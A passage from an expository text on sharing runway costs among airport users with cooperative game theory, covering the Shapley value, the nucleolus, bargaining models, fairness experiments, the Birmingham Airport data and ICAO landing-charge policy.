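| **Total** | | **1.33** | **1.93** | **2.43** | **12.3** |

These weights address A's complaint but make D's worse. They preserve some of the rule's advantages. A still pays nothing towards later segments, and its bill does not rise if D needs a longer runway. Two planes with the same need and weight still pay the same.

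Weights can favour D instead, but D must still pay at least 5, the cost of the last segment, because nobody else needs it. If D's weight falls towards zero while the other weights stay equal, the payments approach 2.67, 4.17, 6.17 and 5.

However, the results depend heavily on the weights. Thomson reports a result by Koster and colleagues (2001) that varying the weights produces every division in the core. Divisions at the edges of the core require zero weights, and a second list of weights then applies to segments whose users all have a weight of zero in the first. For example, weights of about 54, 30, 16 and 0 per cent give the four planes the same bills as the constrained equal contributions rule, 4.33 for each of the smaller planes and 5 for D. The fact that a division is a weighted Shapley allocation therefore shows only that it meets the no-subsidy condition. Any further claim that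 it is fair requires a justification for the weights.

Wear is a poor reason for weighting the whole bill. If D damages the surface more, the airport can charge D separately for the extra repairs, as with the reinforcement in the earlier example. Weighting every cost by wear would also make D pay more for land, which it does not wear out. The number of landings is a better basis because the airport can count them, though it must first decide whether to treat each landing or each airline as a user. Benefit is the basis closest to A's complaint, but the airlines know their profits better than the airport does and have reason to understate them.

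Someone without a stake in the result, or a rule fixed in advance, should therefore set the weights. Oxera's *Pricing signals at airports* (2018) quotes a principle of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, that landing charges should follow the maximum take-off weight stated in an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. This figure is practical because an airline cannot easily misreport it. But it is only a rough guide to what a landing is worth, since a full plane and a half-empty one of the same type have the same maximum weight.

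### Adding revenues to the model

*A further note on the nucleolus of the "airport game"* (Littlechild and Owen, 1976) defines an airport profit game that includes benefits as well as costs. Each user earns revenue from using the runway, and a coalition's value is the profit it could make with a runway of its own. A solution divides the total profit, and a user's fee is its revenue minus its share of that profit.

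In the original version, a coalition could choose the length of its runway but had to build one, so its value could be negative. Brânzei, Iñarra and colleagues (2003), in *An Algorithm for the Nucleolus of Airport Profit Problems*, changed the definition so that a coalition that would lose money builds nothing and has a value of zero. If user $i$ has revenue $b_i$, the value of coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=\max_{R\subseteq S}\Bigl[\sum_{i\in R}b_i-\max_{i\in R}c_i\Bigr],$$

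where the expression in brackets is zero if $R$ is empty.

Suppose every user's revenue is at least its stand-alone cost, as it is when the four planes earn 10, 12, 15 and 20. Serving another member then never reduces a coalition's profit, so $v(S)$ is the coalition's total revenue minus $c(S)$. By additivity, the Shapley value gives each user its own revenue minus its share in the cost game. The profits are 8, 9, 11 and 11, and the fees are again 2, 3, 4 and 9. Because each user keeps its own revenue, the fees would not change even if D's revenue rose from 20 to 200. Adding revenues to the model therefore does not answer A's complaint.

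Littlechild and Owen proved a similar result for the nucleolus, whose fees do not depend on revenues. Brânzei and colleagues apply that result to games in which every user could cover the cost of its own runway.

Revenues do matter when a user could not afford a runway of its own. Suppose D earns only 7. Extending C's runway for D costs 5, so serving D is still worthwhile, but D would refuse to pay its usual share of 9. If D left, the other three would have to cover the remaining cost of 13 themselves.

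| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Usual Shapley share | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Fees if D leaves | 2.67 | 4.17 | 6.17 | – |
| Shapley fees in the profit game | 2.67 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 6 |

Under the profit game, D stays at the airport. If C arrives before D, D adds 7 − 5 = 2 to the total profit. If C is not there yet, extending the runway for D costs at least 7, so D adds nothing. C arrives before D in half of the possible orders, so D's average profit is 1 and its fee is 6. C also gains 1 compared with the case where D leaves, while A and B gain nothing. The extra profit goes to the two planes that produce it, since D is worth serving only because C has already paid for most of the runway.

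D's charge under the nucleolus is also 6 in this case, down from 8.25 when revenues are high. A, B and C could make a profit of 24 without D, D could make nothing alone, and all four together make 26. The nucleolus splits the extra 2 equally between D and the group of three, because that leaves the widest possible margin for both.

If D earned only 4, the last segment would lose money, and it would be best to build a runway for only the other three planes. The profit game can therefore determine who should use the runway as well as what they should pay. But it relies on information that users may have reason to hide, whereas a cost game needs only an engineer's estimates. For example, D's fee falls from 9 to 6 if its operator can convince the airport that D earns 7 instead of 20.

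### When a fair share drives users away

Economists also object that the airport game takes each plane's need as fixed, when an airline can stop flying or change aircraft if the charge is too high. Once the runway is built, its cost is sunk, so charging A its fair share may drive away a user that the airport could have served at almost no extra cost.

Suppose a landing is worth 1.5 to A, 3.5 to B, 6 to C and 20 to D. The total is 31, above the cost of 18, and D would pay for the whole runway by itself, so all four planes should use it.

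| Planes still using the runway | A | B | C | D | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | A |
| B, C and D | – | 3.67 | 4.67 | 9.67 | B |
| C and D | – | – | 6.5 | 11.5 | C |
| D | – | – | – | 18 | Nobody |

A refuses to pay 2 for something worth 1.5 to it. When A leaves, the other bills rise by 0.67 each, which drives B away, and C follows. Their departures save the airport nothing, and landings worth 11 are lost.

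The rule can also affect the size of the aircraft an airline buys. D faces the right price for a longer runway because it pays the full cost of any extension that only it needs, but C does not. Suppose C needs only as much runway as B and considers buying a plane that needs a runway costing 13. Because D already needs a longer runway, the airport's costs would not change, but C's bill would rise from 3 to 4. If the larger plane were worth only 0.5 more to C, the higher charge would stop C from buying it. Thomson notes that the literature he surveys treats needs as fixed, but that in practice the choice of rule can influence them.

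One answer to the objection starts with the case where everyone will use the facility whatever they pay. In *Fairness versus efficiency in charging for the use of common facilities*, Butler and Williams (2002) studied how the faculties of a large university should share the cost of central computing. They used a linear programme, a method for finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. Every such programme has a dual problem, which puts a price on each requirement. The dual gave an efficient allocation of costs, and another optimal solution to it was fair by the criteria of cooperative game theory.

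A runway shows how several sets of prices can all be efficient. Let $p_{ij}$ be what user $i$ pays towards segment $j$. The cheapest plan builds each segment once, and the dual prices are optimal whenever nobody's price is negative and

$$\sum_{i\ge j}p_{ij}=c_j-c_{j-1}\quad\text{for every segment } j .$$

Equal splitting satisfies this condition, and so does charging D for everything. If needs are fixed, both divisions lead to the same runway with the same users, so choosing the fairer one does not reduce efficiency.

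Once users can refuse to pay, the charges affect who uses the facility, and there may be a real conflict. Williams and Butler (2006) prove in *The allocation of shared fixed costs* that no allocation can satisfactorily show both which facilities are viable and what to charge their users. When D earned 7, its usual share of 9 made it look unprofitable to serve, although serving it would have raised total profit by 2.

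Williams had proposed a way around this conflict in a 2005 talk (abstract in University of Edinburgh, 2005). He argued that the only really satisfactory solution is to decide which facilities to provide separately from dividing their cost. An airport would first compare total revenues with total costs to decide which planes to serve, then divide the costs. In the example where three planes left, the Shapley fees in the profit game would be 0.75, 1.75, 3 and 12.5, and all four planes would stay.

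A smaller departure from equal splitting may also be enough. If A pays 1.4 instead of 2 and the other three split the remaining 0.6 equally, their charges rise by 0.2 each, compared with 0.67 if A left. The new charges of 1.4, 3.2, 4.2 and 9.2 are all low enough to keep the planes at the airport, so the operators of B, C and D have little reason to object to A's discount. The operator of a plane with A's needs but higher revenue might object, because it would pay more for the same use of the runway.

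Both solutions require the airport to know what each landing is worth. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) compares methods that give users no reason to misreport what the service is worth to them. Some of these methods serve the efficient set of users but may not cover the cost exactly, while others cover it exactly but may exclude users worth serving.

The airport could, for example, charge each plane only for the net loss that its presence causes the others. A, B and C would pay nothing, because D needs the long runway anyway. D would pay 7, the part of the 18 that the others' combined revenues of 11 could not cover. Nobody could gain by misreporting, and all four planes would stay, but the airport would be 11 short. It could instead offer the planes their Shapley shares and recalculate them whenever a plane refuses. That would cover the full cost,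 but only D would still use the runway.

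## Bargaining models and laboratory experiments

The axioms support charges of 2, 3, 4 and 9 only for people who accept the axioms. The case for the Shapley value would not depend on that acceptance if airlines that cared only about their own bills would agree on these charges through bargaining, or if people with nothing at stake would choose them. Game theorists have built bargaining models to study the first possibility, and economists have run laboratory experiments on both.

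### How selfish bargaining can lead to the Shapley shares

Game theorists call this kind of modelling the Nash program, after John Nash, who started it in 1953. According to Serrano's *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (2020), its original aim was to find the rules of negotiation that underlie a solution already known from its axioms.

In *A Strategic Implementation of the Shapley Value for the Nested Cost-Sharing Problem*, Chun, Hu and Yeh (2017) designed a three-stage game for sharing the cost of facilities like runways. The game respects individual rationality, meaning that no user has to pay more than its stand-alone cost. They proved that its only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome is the Shapley allocation. In such an equilibrium, every player makes the best choice available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so empty threats have no effect.

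In 1996, Hart and Mas-Colell published a bargaining procedure for cooperative games in general that shows how selfish users can arrive at the Shapley shares. One user is chosen at random to propose what everyone will pay. If all the others accept, they pay those amounts. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to drop out, and those remaining start again with a new proposer. In the simplest version, a rejected proposer always drops out, which at an airport would mean building its own runway.

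Suppose only A and B are negotiating, with stand-alone costs of 8 and 11. If A proposes and B refuses, A leaves and B has to pay 11 for its own runway. B will therefore accept any bill up to 11, so A proposes that B pay the full 11 and pays nothing itself. If B proposes, A will likewise accept a bill of up to 8, and B pays the remaining 3. Each is equally likely to propose, so A pays 4 on average and B pays 7, which are their Shapley shares.

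With more users, anyone considering a refusal has to work out what would happen in the smaller group. When D makes a proposal to the other three planes, a refusal would leave those three to share a runway costing 13. They would then pay 2.67, 4.17 and 6.17 on average, so D asks for those amounts and pays the remaining 5.

| Proposer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 9.67 |
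| B | 2.67 | 0 | 5.17 | 10.17 |
| C | 2.67 | 4.17 | 0 | 11.17 |
| D | 2.67 | 4.17 | 6.17 | 5 |
| **Average** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **9** |

The proposer pays only what it adds to the cost of serving the others, like the last plane to arrive in Shapley's imaginary sequence. The others pay what they would pay on average if the proposer had never come. Since each plane is as likely to propose as it is to arrive last, its average payment is the same in the bargaining as in Shapley's sequence.

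In a single negotiation, D pays 5 if it makes the proposal and 11.17 if C does. An operator that negotiates once, for a runway that will last for decades, gets one of these outcomes, not their average. The prediction also assumes that operators care only about their expected payment, not the risk.

In theory, bidding for the role of proposer removes this gamble. When only A and B negotiate, winning the role saves each of them 8, because A pays nothing instead of 8 and B pays 3 instead of 11. If the winner has to pay its bid to the loser, each bids 4, which makes winning and losing equally good. If A wins, it pays 4 to B, which reduces B's cost from 11 to 7. If B wins, it pays 3 for the runway and 4 to A, which reduces A's cost from 8 to 4. Either way, A pays 4 and B pays 7. *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) studies this bidding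 step by comparing two Shapley procedures in the laboratory.

Serrano points out that games like these also usually depend on what each coalition could achieve, so a planner who doesn't know this can't use them unless they are adapted, as many can be. An airport with engineers' estimates has this information, but it can also calculate the Shapley shares directly from those estimates and charge them. The bargaining model is therefore more useful for interpreting the shares than for setting charges.

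### Different bargaining rules, different charges

Suppose the Hart–Mas-Colell procedure is changed so that a refusal ends the negotiation for everyone, and all four planes have to build their own runways. The proposer can then ask each of the others for its full stand-alone cost and keep the whole saving of 32. Each plane proposes a quarter of the time, so each saves 8 on average, and the average payments are 0, 3, 5 and 10, the same as the charges under the constrained equal benefits rule. Self-interested bargaining therefore leads to equal average savings instead of the Shapley shares when a refusal breaks up the whole group rather than removing only the proposer.

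The nucleolus also has a bargaining game, introduced by Arin Aguirre, Iñarra García and Luquin (2006) in *A noncooperative view on two consistent airport cost sharing rules*. Yüksel (2009) describes it step by step in *Games of Sharing Airport Costs*. The largest user, D, proposes a list of payments, and the others respond in turn, from C to A. A plane that accepts pays the proposed amount and leaves. If a plane refuses, a fixed rule divides the cost that remains for it and D. Any reduction in its payment is added to D's, and the next plane responds to the revised proposal.

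In the nucleolus version, a plane that refuses pays half the remaining cost of the runway it needs. Each payment covers the far end of the payer's stretch first. Suppose D asks the other three for 4 each, hoping to pay only 6. The proposed payments of A and B leave 5 of C's 13 uncovered, so C refuses and pays 2.5. Of this, 2 covers the segment that B doesn't need and 0.5 reduces B's cost. After A's proposed 4 is also deducted, 6.5 of B's cost remains, so B refuses and pays 3.25. This leaves 7.25 of A's cost, so A also refuses and pays 3.63. D ends up paying 8.63, more than the 8.25 it would have paid by asking for 3.25 each.

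Arin Aguirre and colleagues found that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to the nucleolus. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The halving alone doesn't explain this result, because the smaller of two users also pays half of its stand-alone cost under the Shapley value and constrained equal benefits. The table shows what happens when the payments cover different parts of the runway. The second column gives the cost that remains for a plane after the other two smaller planes have paid.

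| What each payment covers | Cost remaining for A, B and C | Payments of A, B, C and D | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far end of the payer's stretch | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 8.25 | Nucleolus |
| The start of the runway | 0, 6, 10 | 0, 3, 5, 10 | Constrained equal benefits |
| The segments on the payer's bill | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 9 | Shapley value |

Under all three rules, A, B and C each pay half of the cost that remains for them, so none could lower its bill by refusing. Hu and colleagues built a two-stage game whose only equilibrium outcome is constrained equal benefits, and in 2018 they published a game for the nucleolus. In the later paper, they trace the difference to how each game defines the problem left after some users have paid, which is also how the two rules' axioms differ.

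Yüksel shows more generally that if a rule satisfies right-endpoint consistency and certain monotonicity conditions, and the game uses that rule to settle refusals, the rule's own allocation is always a Nash outcome, though not necessarily the only one. Under constrained equal contributions, for instance, the four planes could pay 4.33, 4.33, 4.33 and 5 in equilibrium, or 4.5, 4.5, 4 and 5. D pays 5 in both cases and is indifferent to how the other three divide the remaining 13.

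According to Serrano, economists have found bargaining games for most of the main cooperative solutions, including the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the core. The existence of such a game is therefore no reason to prefer one rule over another, but the game's procedure might be. Hart and Mas-Colell's game gives every user the same chance to propose, and its rules don't refer to the Shapley value. The game for the nucleolus lets only D propose and applies the nucleolus itself to each pair. Hart and Mas-Colell's game is therefore better evidence for the Shapley value than the other game is for the nucleolus. But it assumes that a proposer whose offer fails leaves while the others continue bargaining, and it is hard to see why airlines at a real airport would have to do this.

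### How impartial people divide money

In a bargaining experiment, a player may accept a division because it seems fair or because holding out seems risky. To separate these motives, de Clippel and Rozen (*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, 2020) asked people to divide money among other people. In their example, three musicians can earn 900 dollars together. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn 800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn 600, 2 and 3 could earn 400, and nobody can perform alone. The Shapley value gives the three musicians 400, 300 and 200 dollars, while an equal split gives them 300 each.

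The experiment had three versions, with six sessions each. In the first, three participants in each session became recipients and took a quiz that determined the contents of their "electronic baskets". The other participants saw how much each combination of baskets was worth, but not how well anyone had done in the quiz. In each of seven rounds, they divided the value of all three baskets among the recipients. One randomly chosen decision by one randomly chosen participant determined what the recipients received. The people making the decisions earned the same whatever they chose, so they had no reason to favour anyone or bargain strategically.

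Nearly all participants split the money equally when the three recipients were interchangeable, but they often chose unequal splits when the recipients were not. The average choices were consistent with symmetry and additivity, and the design enforced efficiency by making participants divide the full amount. But the choices clearly violated the dummy axiom, because recipients who added nothing to any group still received money.

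De Clippel and Rozen show that in these three-person games, a rule that satisfies the other three axioms must be a blend of equal division and the Shapley value. To see why, suppose musicians 1 and 2 earn 1 dollar together and musician 3 adds nothing. By symmetry, 1 and 2 receive the same amount, so the only open question is how much musician 3 receives. Call this amount $t$. It must be the same whichever musician adds nothing. If we add this game to one in which 1 and 3 earn the dollar, for instance, 2 and 3 become interchangeable and must receive the same total, which is possible only if the two values of $t$ are equal. Additivity then determines every other division. The Shapley value has $t=0$ and equal division has $t=1/3$. If a blend gives weight $w$ to the Shapley value, then

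$$t=\frac{1-w}{3}.$$

The estimated weight on the Shapley value was about 37 per cent. At that weight, a recipient who added nothing to a dollar earned by the other two would receive about 21 cents, and the trio's earnings would be split 337, 300 and 263. This single weight explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in average choices, although individuals differed in how far they moved from an equal split towards the Shapley value.

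The blend also described 93 per cent of the participants better than the nucleolus or the egalitarian solution of Dutta and Ray did. This comparison somewhat favours the blend, because it has an adjustable weight and includes equal division as a special case. The nucleolus's poor fit is still notable, since it is a serious rival in theory.

The second version assigned the baskets at random instead of by quiz, and the results hardly changed. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that participants may have treated the quiz results as random too, because they knew so little about how the quiz worked. The third version described the musicians and multiplied the amounts by ten, but the recipients were fictional and nobody received the money. The weight on the Shapley value was about half as large again, at roughly 55 per cent. People may therefore find unequal contributions more relevant when they can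 see where those contributions come from, though the switch to fictional recipients could also have made a difference.

The support for additivity may not extend to other kinds of games. Two later online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants, used the same approach but varied what each player could earn alone. Participants' choices were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the Shapley value. They gave much more weight to what individuals could earn alone, and they violated both additivity and the dummy axiom. Every plane using a runway has a stand-alone cost, which is usually the first number people see, and people who focus on these costs might prefer proportional charges.

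### Bargaining with real players

People bargaining for themselves may not reach the Shapley shares, even under procedures that lead to them in theory. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compared two such procedures in *An experiment on the Nash program*. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a player proposes a full division and the others accept or refuse. In Eyal Winter's, players take turns committing to the amount they want for joining a group, and a group can form once it earns enough to meet its members' demands. The expected equilibrium outcome of both procedures, before play begins, is the Shapley value.

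In the laboratory, players were better at cooperating and agreeing on an efficient outcome when they made offers, but the divisions better reflected their positions in the game when they made demands. The equilibrium theory does not predict these differences between the two procedures.

Failing to agree on a runway could be far more expensive than dividing its cost imperfectly. If D built its own runway and the other three shared one, the total cost would rise from 18 to 31. An airport choosing between the two procedures might therefore prefer the one based on offers, even if the resulting charges were further from the Shapley shares.

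Repeated bargaining makes the results harder to interpret, because an unequal division may be a punishment for earlier behaviour and so reveal little about what the players consider fair. De Clippel and Rozen cite a 2012 experiment by Nash, Nagel and colleagues in which three players bargained 40 times, and aggressive demands by one player led to aggressive demands by the others.

### From earnings to a runway bill

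The musicians were dividing earnings, whereas airlines divide a cost. The Shapley value gives the same charges whether it is used to divide the cost or the savings from sharing. The four planes can divide the cost of 18, or they can divide the 32 that they save by sharing and subtract each plane's saving from its stand-alone cost. Either way, they pay 2, 3, 4 and 9. Equal division gives different charges, with each plane paying 4.5 if they split the cost, but 0, 3, 5 and 10 if they split the savings.

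The blend that de Clippel and Rozen found is mostly equal division, so its predictions for a runway depend heavily on how people see the problem.

| Division | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 37 per cent Shapley, 63 per cent equal division of the cost | 3.58 | 3.94 | 4.32 | 6.16 |
| 37 per cent Shapley, 63 per cent equal division of the savings | 0.74 | 3 | 4.63 | 9.63 |

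A pays more than its Shapley share if people think in terms of the bill, and less if they think in terms of savings. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely. Both divisions meet the no-subsidy condition. When people divide the bill, a weight of at least one ninth on the Shapley value is enough to ensure that A, B and C together pay no more than the 13 their own runway would cost.

The violation of the dummy axiom is the result least safely applied to airports. Giving 21 cents to a musician who contributed nothing is generous and costs the other two little. The airport equivalent would be charging an operator for a runway it doesn't use, which many people would find harder to justify. Concern for the worst-off may also be weaker when the recipients are airlines instead of individuals, because an airline's bill is a poor measure of how well off anyone is.

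Seeing the segments might also change people's choices. Participants in the musician experiment saw only what each group could earn, with nothing like a stretch of runway that some users need and others don't. Thomson's remark that newcomers often suggest segment splitting by themselves concerns problems where the segments are obvious. His remark is therefore compatible with the experiment, even though segment splitting satisfies the dummy axiom and the participants' choices did not.

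An experiment with the four planes could test this explanation. One group would see only the stand-alone costs of 8, 11, 13 and 18, a second would see the runway segments and which planes need each one, and a third would see the savings from sharing. If only the second group chose charges close to 2, 3, 4 and 9, the appeal of the Shapley shares would depend on how the airport presents its costs. If all three groups did, the preference for equal division among musicians would be weak evidence of how people would divide the cost of a runway.

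## Runway data and real landing charges

A real airport handles thousands of aircraft movements, and some types of aircraft use it far more than others. Littlechild and Thompson applied the Shapley value and the nucleolus to Birmingham Airport in England for 1968–69. To their knowledge, this was the largest numerical application of game theory up to then. They wanted to assess how large the runway should be and how much each type of aircraft should pay for it.

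### Birmingham Airport in 1968–69

The study covers 11 aircraft types and 13,572 movements. For each type, the data give the number of movements, the average fee, the maintenance cost per movement and an assumed capital cost for the runway it needs. They also include the average benefit of a movement and the estimated cost of diverting one.

Bernárdez Ferradás and colleagues supply these data with their software package. Their manual divides the total into 6,876 take-offs and 6,876 landings, which would make 13,752 movements. But the figures for the separate types add up to 13,572, half of which is 6,786, so the manual swaps two digits.

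The table lists the aircraft types in order of the runway they need. Both sets of fees divide the capital cost and treat each movement as a separate user.

| Aircraft type | Movements | Capital cost of its runway (£) | Shapley fee (£) | Nucleolus fee (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship | 42 | 65,899 | 4.86 | 7.89 |
| Viscount 800 | 9,555 | 76,725 | 5.66 | 7.89 |
| Trident | 288 | 95,200 | 10.30 | 7.89 |
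| Britannia | 303 | 97,200 | 10.85 | 7.89 |
| Caravelle | 151 | 97,436 | 10.92 | 7.89 |
| BAC One-Eleven | 1,315 | 98,142 | 11.13 | 7.89 |
| Vanguard | 505 | 102,496 | 13.40 | 7.89 |
| Comet 4B | 1,128 | 104,849 | 15.07 | 7.89 |
| Britannia 300 | 151 | 113,322 | 44.80 | 40.15 |
| Convair Coronado | 112 | 115,440 | 60.61 | 40.15 |
| Boeing 707 | 22 | 117,676 | 162.24 | 103.46 |

The Friendship, a small propeller airliner, needs only the first segment. All 13,572 movements share that segment's cost of £65,899, so each pays £4.86. The Viscount, which made 70 per cent of the movements, pays 80 pence more for a second segment that almost every other plane also needs.

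The Boeing 707 pays 33 times as much as the Friendship, although the runway it needs costs less than twice as much. Most of the difference comes from the last segment. It costs only £2,236, but just 22 movements need it, so each pays £101.64. The fee also jumps between the Comet and the larger Britannia, because only 285 movements share the £8,473 segment that the Britannia needs and the Comet doesn't.

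Under the nucleolus, the eight aircraft types with the smallest runway needs all pay the same charge per movement. A runway long enough for all eight costs £104,849, and together they made 13,287 movements. Sönmez's formula divides a group's cost by one more than its number of movements, which gives £7.89 for these eight types, the lowest figure for any group. The constrained equal contributions rule, which nearly coincides with the nucleolus when there are many movements, would also charge these eight types £7.89, the next two £40.27 and the 707 £101.64.

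The choice between the Shapley value and the nucleolus matters most to the operators of Viscounts. They pay about £54,000 in total under the Shapley value and £75,400 under the nucleolus, a difference of 18 per cent of the runway's cost. The 707's total falls under the nucleolus, but only from about £3,570 to £2,280, because it flew so rarely.

The 707's Shapley fee is not very stable because it depends on only 22 movements. With 44 movements, the fee would have dropped to about £107, while total payments for 707s would have risen to about £4,710. An airport that publishes its fees in advance has to forecast the traffic on each segment. If fewer large planes arrive than it expects, it will not recover the full cost.

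The results also depend on which movements the study counts, especially for small aircraft. A table in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, titled *Air navigation services*, lists 53,182 movements at Birmingham in 1968, almost four times as many as the study. The table does not divide them by aircraft type, but many could have been light aircraft. Suppose the other 39,610 movements needed a runway costing £40,000. Splitting that £40,000 among all 53,182 movements would reduce the fee for the smallest airliner, the Friendship, from £4.86 to £2.66. The fee for the largest, the 707, would fall by the same £2.20, but only to about £160.

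In the manual's example, the charge for each type of plane is its share of the capital cost plus its own maintenance cost per movement, so types that need more maintenance are charged for it directly.

The figures on benefits and diversion help to decide how long the runway should be, a question Littlechild and Thompson studied with linear programming. The last segment, for example, is worth building only if using Birmingham is worth an average of at least £101.64 more per 707 movement than the best alternative.

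The Birmingham calculation shows that the rule is practical, since an airport can work out a complete tariff with eleven divisions, and most of the resulting fees are between £5 and £15. It does not show whether the airlines would have considered the fees fair. Viscount operators had an obvious reason to prefer the Shapley value to the nucleolus, while Comet operators had as much reason to prefer the nucleolus.

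### Who counts as a user?

*Airport Problems* (2014) describes the users of a runway as "airlines (or rather plane movements)". The correction in brackets greatly affects the charges. If the 11 aircraft types at Birmingham counted as 11 users, each type would pay the same total for the first segment, however often it flew.

| Each user is | Fee per Friendship movement (£) | Fee per Viscount movement (£) | Fee per 707 movement (£) |
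|---|---|---|---|
| One movement | 4.86 | 5.66 | 162.24 |
| One aircraft type | 142.64 | 0.74 | 777.54 |

Both rows are Shapley values. In the second row, a Friendship pays almost 200 times as much as a Viscount, though it needs a shorter runway, because the Friendship's 42 movements have to cover the same share of the first segment's cost as the Viscount's 9,555. Few people would call that equal treatment. When movements are the users, a type's share of the cost grows with its traffic, and two planes with the same needs pay the same fee each time they use the runway.

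Charging by movement ignores that airlines pay the bills and negotiate with the airport on behalf of their planes. Guillermo Owen, who had worked with Littlechild on airport games, proposed a version of the Shapley value in 1977 for players who belong to groups. Vazquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado (1997), in *Owen's coalitional value and aircraft landing fees*, applied this method to runways, with airlines as the groups.

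The Owen value also averages over orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which members of the same group arrive one after another. Suppose A and B belong to one airline, C to a second and D to a third. The order B, D, A, C is excluded because D comes between two planes of the same airline, and 12 of the 24 possible orders remain.

For a runway, this leads to splitting each segment twice. The airlines that need the segment share its cost equally, and each airline then divides its part equally among its own movements that need it. If $a_j$ airlines need segment $j$, and $m_{ij}$ is the number of movements by user $i$'s airline that need it, user $i$ pays

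$$x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{c_j-c_{j-1}}{a_j\,m_{ij}} .$$

The proof is the same as for the Shapley value, applied first to the airlines and then to the movements within each airline.

Three airlines now share the segment that costs 8, so each pays 2.67. A and B, which belong to the same airline, split its share at 1.33 each. Their airline also pays a third of the segment that costs 3, all of it for B. Together A and B pay 3.67 instead of 5, while C and D each pay 0.67 more than before.

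| Airlines | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate airlines | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| A and B in one airline | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 9.67 |
| C and D in one airline | 2.67 | 4.17 | 3.08 | 8.08 |

An airline's total under the Owen value depends only on its largest plane and on the largest planes of the other airlines. The airline that owns A and B pays the Shapley share of a single user whose runway costs 11, and it would pay the same if it owned a hundred planes of A's size. Extra landings add nothing to its charge as long as none of them needs a longer runway. The Owen value therefore avoids the main efficiency objection to equal splitting, which is that it drives away flights that add nothing to the cost of the runway. But an airline with one flight a year pays as much as a competitor with thousands of flights by the same type of plane.

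Airlines can also lower their charges under this method by merging. If two airlines merge, they count once instead of twice on every segment they both need. Their combined bill can't rise, and it falls if a third airline shares any of those segments. The other airlines make up the difference. When C and D merge, for example, A's bill rises from 2 to 2.67, although nothing about A or the runway has changed.

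One can defend this as a discount for large customers, and it may seem fair to someone who regards each airline as a single party to an agreement. It is harder to defend to a passenger on a small airline, whose flight uses the runway in the same way. The symmetry axiom doesn't settle the disagreement, because what it requires depends on whether airlines or individual flights count as users.

Vazquez-Brage and colleagues extended the Birmingham exercise by applying the Owen value, which takes account of who operates each flight, to Labacolla airport in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. Sixteen years later, in *Coalitional values and cost allocation problems*, Costa and García-Jurado (2013) still described cost sharing among grouped users as a wide and largely unexplored field, and they listed open questions about airport games.

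A flight may not belong to a single airline. Under a code-sharing agreement, several airlines sell seats on the same flight under their own flight numbers. Saavedra-Nieves and Fiestras-Janeiro (2025), in *A contemporary approach on revisited cost allocation using airport games*, handle this case with the configuration value, which extends the Owen value to overlapping groups. They give a new characterisation of the value and derive an exact formula for runways that requires only the data of the airport problem. They then calculate fees for a Spanish airport with code-sharing.

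To see how overlapping groups affect the division, suppose the airlines of A and C both sell seats on B, so the four planes form the groups {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}. The groups arrive in random order, and so do the planes within each group. A plane that belongs to two groups arrives with whichever group comes first.

Each group covers a third of the segment costing 8. B pays half of the first group's share and half of the second's, 2.67 in total. For the segment costing 3, B pays 1 because it is the only plane in its first group that needs the segment, and 0.5 because it is one of two in its second group that do. The final payments are 1.33 for A, 4.17 for B, 2.83 for C and 9.67 for D.

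B pays more than it would as a separate airline because it shares the costs of two groups. The formula allocates this charge to the flight, and the two airlines still have to agree on how to divide it. With the same runway and the same four planes, B's charge can be 2.33, 3 or 4.17, depending on commercial arrangements that don't affect the cost.

### What airports charge for now

Actual landing charges are rarely based on runway segments. The International Civil Aviation Organization's charging policies for its member states, now in their tenth edition, set out four main principles: non-discrimination, cost-relatedness, transparency and consultation with users (ICAO, 2024). These are recommendations, but the rule against charging foreign airlines more than domestic ones for similar services comes from the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation.

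Several of the policies resemble the axioms. Under them, users should together bear the "full and fair share" of an airport's cost, which is close to the efficiency axiom, though income from shops and other businesses may cover part of it. In general, users should not pay for "facilities and services they do not use", which is close to the dummy axiom. An airport should also divide its costs on an objective basis before it considers what users can afford. This fits the Shapley value, which depends only on costs.

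Non-discrimination, however, is weaker than symmetry. It requires the same conditions for foreign and domestic airlines with similar operations but does not define which differences between aircraft justify different charges. A tariff based on weight and one based on segments could both satisfy it.

ICAO's policy bases landing charges on an aircraft's certified maximum take-off weight, though airports may take other factors into account. At congested airports or busy times, a fixed charge per aircraft can replace the weight-based charge or be combined with it. Under this policy, the distance flown should not affect the charge. But a plane carries more fuel and needs more runway to take off for a long flight than for a short one, so the policy excludes a factor that affects the cost of the runway it needs.

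Oxera's *Charging structures at airports* (2005) describes the usual combination of charges as a landing charge per tonne, a charge per departing passenger and a parking fee after a free period. It points out that these charges are simple, but they don't necessarily reflect what a flight adds to the airport's costs and don't ration scarce capacity efficiently.

Birmingham now uses this kind of tariff. Birmingham Airport's *Fees and Charges 2023-2024* (2023) sets a runway charge of £14.85 per tonne, a navigation charge of £4.98 per tonne and a passenger charge of £16.38. For a 78-tonne jet leaving with 170 passengers, these come to £1,158, £388 and £2,785, so the runway charge is about a quarter of the total. If the plane leaves half empty, the passenger charge halves and the other two stay the same.

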